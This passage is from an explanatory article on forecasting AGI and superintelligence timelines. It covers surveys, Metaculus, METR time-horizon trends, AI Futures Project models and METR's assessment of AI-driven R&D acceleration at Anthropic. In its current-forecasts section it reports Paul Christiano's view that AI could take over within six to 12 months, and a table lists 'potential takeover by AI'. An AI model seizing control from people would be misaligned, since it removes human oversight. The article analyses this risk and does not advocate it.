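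Those dates are easy to misread. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The year by which the typical expert thinks AGI is as likely as not is therefore later than 2050. (The sum is rough, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people.)

### Forecasting platforms

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability distribution for a question and revise it whenever they like. The site combines the entries into a community forecast and scores each forecaster once the answer is known. Each question has written rules for what counts as a yes.

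Two Metaculus questions about AGI attract the most attention. "Weakly general AI" requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test (convincing judges in conversation that it is human), score well on a school mathematics exam, solve a set of language puzzles and learn an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" must pass a harder Turing test and also assemble a model car from instructions, so its forecast date depends partly on robotics. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the weaker system, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the stronger one, from about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 forecasts of this type had shortened from about 50 years ahead to about five, even for questions that include robotics.

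These dates are only as meaningful as the rules for deciding whether a system qualifies. A system could transform AI research and still not qualify because nobody had tested it on the Atari game, or it could pass every test while lacking most of what people mean by general intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes platforms for offering few questions and says disputes over the rules often surprise forecasters. Scoring is also much less useful over long periods, because someone who predicts 2032 today gets no feedback for years, and a good record on next month's elections may not carry over to long-range questions.

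AI systems may soon supply many of these estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it on conditional questions, which take the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Any forecast of superintelligence that assumes nobody slows development is also conditional.

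### Extending a trend

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the trend that forecasters use most. It pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long each task takes them, then gives the same tasks to AI models. The models succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

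If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, a forecaster can calculate when it will reach any chosen length:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current).

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. In its May 2026 update, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it had tested in March, had a time horizon of 16 hours or more. A person works about 2,000 hours in a year, which is 125 times as long as 16 hours. Seven doublings multiply a number by 128, so a horizon of one work-year is about seven doublings away.

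METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a different doubling time for each starting point, and the predicted date of superintelligence depends heavily on which one the forecaster picks.

| Period used to measure the trend | Doubling time | Time needed | Work-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 620 days | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 913 days | September 2028 |
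| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1,365 days | December 2029 |

Raising the target from one work-year to ten adds only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the middle rate. The starting value is uncertain because METR has too few long tasks to measure reliably beyond 16 hours. If the true figure in March was 32 hours, every date in the table comes one doubling time earlier.

A steady doubling time is an assumption. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that the trend should eventually curve upwards, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has no finite horizon. If the next doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last, seven doublings take about 680 days, and the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days, or 3.6 years. The trend could also slow down if chips, electricity or investment run short.

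Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later part. The best fit on METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and Epoch AI's own Capabilities Index (ECI) was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On any single measure, however, several curves that keep accelerating fitted about as well, so the data do not determine the growth rate.

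The ECI combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. The method behind such indexes gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. Researchers can therefore compare models that took different tests, such as an old model that was never given the hardest questions and a new one for which the easy questions are trivial. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports recent growth of 14 points a year by Epoch AI's count and 16.4 by OpenAI's internal version.

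No ECI score corresponds to superintelligence, so forecasters convert ECI points into a measure that is easier to interpret. A common rule of thumb equates five points with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's middle figure. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule is based on models that METR had already measured.

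### Why a work-year of software is not superintelligence

If the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in September 2028, an AI would succeed half the time at software projects that take a competent professional a year. That would be a major achievement, but well short of superintelligence.

The tasks are the main reason for the gap. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) notes that METR's tasks are fairly cleanly specified problems in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where a computer can often check the answer. Developers can train AI on such problems automatically by rewarding successful attempts, and they have strong commercial reasons to do so. Progress elsewhere may be slower. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure it examined, which gives a model five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools. That record is short,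 so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration.

"A year of work" also overstates what a model can do, because METR's human testers are new to the code. Wiblin thinks someone who already knew it might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, a model at its 50% horizon always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group, so a second attempt is less useful than a 50% success rate suggests. A company that replaced its engineers with such a model would be unable to finish about a third of their projects.

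Extrapolating the horizon therefore gives, at best, the date of an important step in AI research. To date superintelligence itself, forecasters also need to explain what AI would do with that ability.

### Modelling the research process

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed public attempt to put a date on superintelligence. Its model represents AI progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. An algorithm that gets the same result with a tenth of the computing power counts as a tenfold increase. The model estimates how much effective compute AGI needs by extending trends in what AI can do, whereas older models relied on comparisons with the human brain, as Moravec did.

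*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the path into three stages.

1. AI automates coding. The stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's entire programming staff. The model starts from METR's trend and a guess about the time horizon such a system would need. It then allows for slower growth in computing and staff, for faster research as AI takes over some of the work, and for doublings that become easier.
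2. AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human and which makes human researchers unnecessary. How long this takes depends on how quickly taste improves and on how far a shortage of computing for experiments limits the gains from fast coding.
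3. AI improves itself with no human researchers. The model estimates when it will pass further milestones, including TED-AI and superintelligence.

The model also defines "much better than the best humans" more exactly, to mean that a superintelligence's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional across virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the third stage, each further gain in capability takes more research effort as the easy ideas run out, but the AI's taste also improves, so it gets more from every experiment. The result is an explosion if taste improves fast enough that each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with no additional computing. Otherwise, progress slows until someone supplies more chips. Depending on the values used for the unknowns, simulations range from superintelligence within months of a SAR to an explosion that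 starts but loses speed.

Nobody has observed the third stage, so the modellers have to assume that relationships estimated while humans did nearly all the research will still hold when humans do none of it. They describe their conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else as very rough, and say that only some of the model's values rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

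Changing a single guess can move the date noticeably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had assumed that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he reduced that to one year. If the horizon doubles every four months, as he assumes, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Changes to the model have moved the date even further. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did, mostly because the modellers had changed how they represented automated research, rather than because AI had progressed more slowly than they expected.

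By August 2026 the forecasters had lost some faith in time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

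5 months × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The target is easier to defend than a time horizon, but the starting value is harder to measure. Kokotajlo considered estimates of the starting value from 1.04, his approximate lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. A starting value of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, while 4 gives autumn 2027.

The project combines these methods with a third, based on revenue, and each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgement. For the Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's August median was November 2027, with a 90% chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, and he did not reach 90% until October 2070. They used the same model, but their 90% dates were about forty years apart, mostly because Lifland allowed for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

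To date superintelligence, forecasters must also estimate how long after the Automated Coder it would arrive. In the December 2025 version, Lifland gave a 30% chance that it would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would within three. Most published summaries leave this estimate out, although it is the least certain part of the forecast.

### The objection from real research work

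In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the trends behind these forecasts describe test conditions and greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own researchers' use of AI, he calculates that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates derived from the ECI and METR's trend are 41 and 33 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also finds that the gap is widening.

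Google's nine minutes comes from a chart published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers a single period, so it says nothing about growth. OpenAI has published more. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", gave estimated rates at which agents complete tasks without human help:

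| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are far lower than METR's benchmark would suggest. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours should succeed on most four-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents fail on more than half of them.

Naam got the 16 minutes by adjusting OpenAI's own, lower figure upwards, because some failures come from impossible or ambiguous requests and from broken tools. The published success rates allow a rough check. METR's type of curve is a straight line if success is expressed in log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and task length in doublings. If the midpoints of the two groups are taken as 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours, the October rate falls from 46% to 35% between them, a drop of 0.46 in log-odds for one doubling of length. Going from 46% up to 80% takes a rise of 1.55, or 3.4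 halvings of length, and 2.8 hours halved 3.4 times is about 16 minutes.

The match is this close partly by luck. The same calculation would have given 20 minutes with 34% instead of 35%, and 13 minutes with 36%. But the calculation does support the scale of Naam's figure, which is minutes rather than hours.

His claim about slow growth is harder to confirm. The same calculation on the March rates gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes, so that horizon hardly rose in seven months, although rounding in the published rates could hide a fair amount of growth. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is only slightly slower than METR's middle rate of 131 days. Agents improved a lot on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones, so whether progress looks fast or slow depends largely on the success rate chosen.

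A work-year is 7,500 times as long as 16 minutes, Naam's starting point for October 2026, so reaching it takes about 13 doublings. If each doubling takes 89 days, the horizon reaches a work-year in December 2029; at 131 days, in May 2031; and at 196 days, in September 2033. These dates are two to four years later than those from the benchmark calculation, partly because Naam's starting point requires 80% success instead of 50%. Using OpenAI's 50% figure of 2.2 hours and its five-month doubling time gives late 2030. If the horizon at 80% success grows as slowly as Naam believes, all the dates that start from 16 minutes are too early.

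Defenders of the benchmark can reply that the two figures measure different things, so a 33-fold gap between them doesn't show that either is wrong. METR times people who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that METR's own staff expected an expert to be up to ten times as fast. That alone could explain much of the gap. The two measurements also count different things as failure. A benchmark task has a clear goal and working tools, while a busy researcher may give an agent a vague request and then step in because the agent misunderstood it. If one request in ten is impossible for anybody, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to score 80%. If one in five is impossible, it has to complete all the rest.

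Unlike a benchmark's fixed problems, the tasks also change over time, because researchers hand over different work as they come to trust their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the improvement since March. They could equally hide improvement if researchers now delegate harder problems of the same length. Success rates also vary widely around the average. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write software for running finished models.

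This reply supports using the benchmark to measure how fast AI is improving, since a fair comparison over time needs fixed tasks. It gives less support to forecasts that use the benchmark to measure how far AI is from automating the work. An Automated Coder or a SAR would have to let a company manage without its people, whose work includes dealing with vague requests, broken tools and unfamiliar systems. Naam's evidence is more relevant to whether AI can do that, so forecasts that still date automation from a 16-hour horizon should be at least a couple of years later. His objection is weaker against forecasts based on coding uplift, which already reflects how useful AI is at work, although estimates of uplift often rely on staff's reports about themselves.

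### Current forecasts

Forecasters sharply shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

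Zvi Mowshowitz, reacting to the same news in his newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano's forecast is about a possible loss of human control, so it doesn't give a median date for AI reaching any level of ability.

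At the other end of the range, Ege Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2025 that he expected AI to be able to fully replace a remote worker in around 2045. The entry below records that view, which predates the coding agents of 2026.

The table gives no date for superintelligence itself. Its rows cover very different events, so comparing the dates alone would exaggerate the disagreement. The November entries are not independent, since they all draw on METR's assessment of a single company, and OpenAI's entry is a target the company set for itself. But different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. TED-AI and the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI are similar, yet one group gives TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the Institute's experts expect AGI around 2050.

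| Who | Milestone | Date or probability | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, as reported by Mowshowitz | Potential takeover by AI | Within 6 to 12 months | Development continues at its present pace | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | SAR: makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
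| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder: replaces a company's programmers | Median November 2027 | Development as fast as is technically feasible | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher working under human supervision | By March 2028 (a target) | None given | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI": conversation, exam, puzzles and a video game | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
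| Metaculus | "First general AI system": harder tests, plus assembling a model car | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Erdil | AI that can replace a remote worker outright | Around 2045 | None given | April 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
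| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 (80% likely) | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines outperform humans at every task | Median 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | Late 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Science continues without major disruption | Late 2023 |

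## Is AI speeding up its own development enough to bring superintelligence soon?

Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. The forecasters who moved their dates in November 2026 to 2027 did so largely because they think a weak form of this feedback loop is already running inside Anthropic. Whether they are right depends on how much AI now speeds up AI research and whether each gain makes the next one come sooner.

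### The feedback loop

AI researchers think of a change to a model or its training, write the code to try it, run an experiment and interpret the result. If AI does some of this work, a company finishes its next model earlier. If that model is better at research, the company finishes the following one earlier still. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work. The pace of progress keeps rising only if AI's contribution grows faster than the work each improvement takes.

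The balance between the two comes down to one number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. (When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much.) If S is efficiency and E is all the research effort so far, then

S ∝ E^r.

Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but doubling S again requires E to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings come faster and faster if r is above 1, at a steady pace if r equals 1, and more and more slowly if r is below 1.

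Small differences in r matter a great deal. If the first doubling takes four months, the formula gives these times for ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.1 years |

If r stayed above 1 forever, efficiency would become infinite within a finite time, which is impossible. So r has to fall below 1 eventually, and nobody knows how capable AI would be by then.

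In principle, researchers can estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency trebles in a period when total effort doubles, r is 1.58. But effort is hard to measure, because it includes the number of staff, their skill and the computing they use for experiments. If total effort had also trebled, r would be 1, and the forecast would change from an explosion to steady growth.

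Past growth also came from labour and experimental computing increasing together. If the two matter equally and only labour doubles, research effort rises by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Labour alone would then sustain an acceleration only if r were above 2. More efficient software also means that many experiments need less computing, which lowers the required r towards 1. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed this problem for METR in July 2026, drawing on a new paper that models whether the feedback could sustain itself.

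### The part of the work left to people

Until AI can do all of the research, the remaining human work limits the gain. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

times as fast. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold gives 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3. Even an infinitely fast AI could not raise this above 10, because people would still need as long as before for the last tenth. If AI did 99% of the work at infinite speed, the limit would be 100. Automating the last few tasks could therefore speed up research more than automating all the earlier ones did.

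Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take 60% of a researcher's time and is now eight times as fast, the formula implies that the whole job is only 2.1 times as fast. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used economic models and similarly concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. His conclusion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

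### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power used for training, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

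In return for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material.

METR's central published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

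Much of this result comes from a few unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the system card (the technical document published with a model) for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it includes unreleased models. The released models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no lasting change of pace.

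*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest estimate is below the 95% interval, so that interval understates the uncertainty. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, in which case part of its acceleration would end once it had caught up. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do.

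METR weighed all this, including the redacted evidence, and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team did not fully agree.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

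METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that number highly uncertain. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and does not yet make the most important contributions on its own, though there are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

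Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is redacted, so outsiders can assess little of it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points to one published clue, that the acceleration began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the coincidence is weak evidence. Rodriguez also notes that the faster pace has lasted, which is a better reason to credit AI. A burst of hiring, a new dataset or a single discovery could have started the acceleration but probably wouldn't have sustained it for a full year.

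METR also saw no shortage of computing, data or new algorithmic ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, and METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it learned more. METR's finding is some reason to think that r has not yet fallen very low. It doesn't show that r is above 1, because Anthropic's stock of chips was growing throughout.

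Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

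### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's August risk report put the increase at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

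On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, the company had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the company expects its research to go. The statement to investors is therefore partly a forecast, and adds less to METR's measurements than a separate measurement would.

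### How fast would the researchers have to be?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that AI has to speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

First, capability depends on the computing power used for training as well as on software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computing still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software originally supplied two-thirds of the progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

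Second, software progress needs experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and computing for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in software progress, so a gain of 2 to 3 times requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human staff grows at about the same rate as before, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of faster progress, AI may need to make researchers about ten times as fast to maintain it.

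In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company equally. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

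The economist Karthik Tadepalli reverses the argument, reasoning that if AI has not made researchers anywhere near ten times as fast, it cannot be doubling the pace of progress. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines a sevenfold speed-up, which he had earlier used to explain METR's result. He calculates that a company with that much help should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing, rather than give up its best AI. He doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

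The 98% figure follows if a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Making everyone seven times as fast then has the same effect as having 49 times as many people. That would roughly offset losing 98% of the staff, which leaves about one person in 50.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep using the best AI rather than return to GPT-5.2. By the same square-root rule, giving up 40% of staff corresponds to a speed-up of √(1 ÷ 0.6), or about 1.3. Tadepalli estimates that this would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

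The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because OpenAI asked about the advantage over an older model, GPT-5.2, while Anthropic's polls asked about the advantage over having no AI. OpenAI's answers therefore leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. The two companies may also differ. But OpenAI's question is better because it asks researchers what they would give up. Researchers who estimate their productivity directly can easily say "12 times as productive" based on one afternoon in which an agent finished a week's coding.

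Cotra's first two steps can also be applied to smaller accelerations. If AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, researchers need to work about 4 to 6 times as fast, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the true acceleration is the pooled 1.4 and AI causes 80% of it, they need to work only 2 to 3 times as fast, which is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate.

### The forecast for 2027

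Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which accounts for roughly 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. By that estimate, AI's contribution was five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

It was also far ahead of what their own model had predicted. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. They explored several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

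They then used several methods to date a superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

| Method | What it assumes | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does keep following their trend | Late 2027 |
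| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point of capability speeds up research by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software progress alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures model | Only simulations that match the 1.7 estimate count | Median February 2027 |

After weighing these results, the forecasters settled on a SAR in 2027 as likely, with a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

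The agreement in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model, the labour method relies on staff's self-reports, and several of the others depend on data from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration, or AI's share in it, several of these dates would move later together. But the first four methods leave out any further speedup from automation itself, which could make their dates too late.

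The February date comes from the full model. Lifland and colleagues ran it with its existing range of assumptions and kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical simulation they kept, AI already matched the median human researcher's taste in September. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because growth tended to be less steep in the simulations that met both conditions.

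Filtering of this kind makes the strong assumption that the 1.7 is correct. The August model gave a 4% chance, or odds of 1 to 24, that the true figure was at least 1.7. By Bayes' rule, someone who fully trusted that model would need METR's findings to be 24 times as likely if the figure were at least 1.7 as if it were lower, before considering the two possibilities equally likely. METR's findings are probably not that decisive, since METR would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3.

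The forecasters had good reason not to trust the August model so fully, however. Its values were partly guesses, and Lifland had already allowed for mistakes in it. Mowshowitz notes that there had also been a warning six weeks before METR's, when the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A large revision was reasonable, but the evidence does not justify treating 1.7 as settled. February 2027 is best read as the date if METR's central estimates are right and the model, which had just failed a test, describes automated research correctly.

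### Other explanations for the faster pace

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets Anthropic's scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. When Ord allows for that jump in the trend line, he finds that progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

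Shlegeris replies in defence of METR's judgement but gives outsiders no way to check it. Readers who trust METR can reasonably start from a figure near 2, but the choice is harder for those who accept only published evidence, because Ord's reading and METR's pooled estimate both give 1.4.

Tadepalli's main alternative explanation is faster growth in the computing used for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing but, he says, not in experimental computing. His first calculations, like Cotra's, assumed that experimental computing had stayed on its earlier trend. He now thinks this very unlikely, because a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

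Based on a model by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, he estimates that if experimental computing ran at twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even without extra help from AI. If that effect multiplies with the 1.10 to 1.12 that he derives from OpenAI's survey, the total is between 1.36 and 1.39. That closely matches the lower estimates of the acceleration but falls well short of 1.9. Tadepalli's explanation therefore works best if METR's headline figure is too high. If the figure is right, either AI helps researchers much more than OpenAI's survey suggests or experimental computing has grown very fast.

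Even if extra chips explain part of the gain, AI may have caused that part indirectly, because Anthropic might have bought fewer chips for experiments if AI had not made its researchers more productive. But a feedback loop that needs more chips in each cycle can run only as fast as the company can obtain them. It could not produce the explosion on fixed hardware that r above 1 describes.

Google DeepMind's recovery is some evidence that AI help is not yet the main driver of AI progress. In Tadepalli's account, the company had fallen well behind by the middle of 2026, then largely closed the gap with its Gemini Carbon and Neon models, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. If AI help were the main driver, the company with the best internal AI should have been pulling away. But Anthropic may still have a large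 lead in unreleased models, and Tadepalli accepts that it probably does.

Rodriguez cites Tadepalli as an economist who checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced. Tadepalli did write that, but by 22 November he had become much less comfortable with that position.

### From AI research to every other field

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is superhuman at one job, while top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and superintelligence cover virtually all cognitive work. The AI Futures model treats the latter two as later milestones that a SAR would reach by doing more AI research. Tadepalli points out that many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late dispute this step in particular, and that METR's assessment contains no evidence about it.

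Their doubt is mostly about data. AI research gives unusually quick feedback, since a company can try a new training method on a small model and measure the result within days. Nobody can find out that quickly whether a diplomatic strategy worked or whether a manager hired the right person. If AI can learn such work only from its results, faster software research won't help much until somebody has collected those results.

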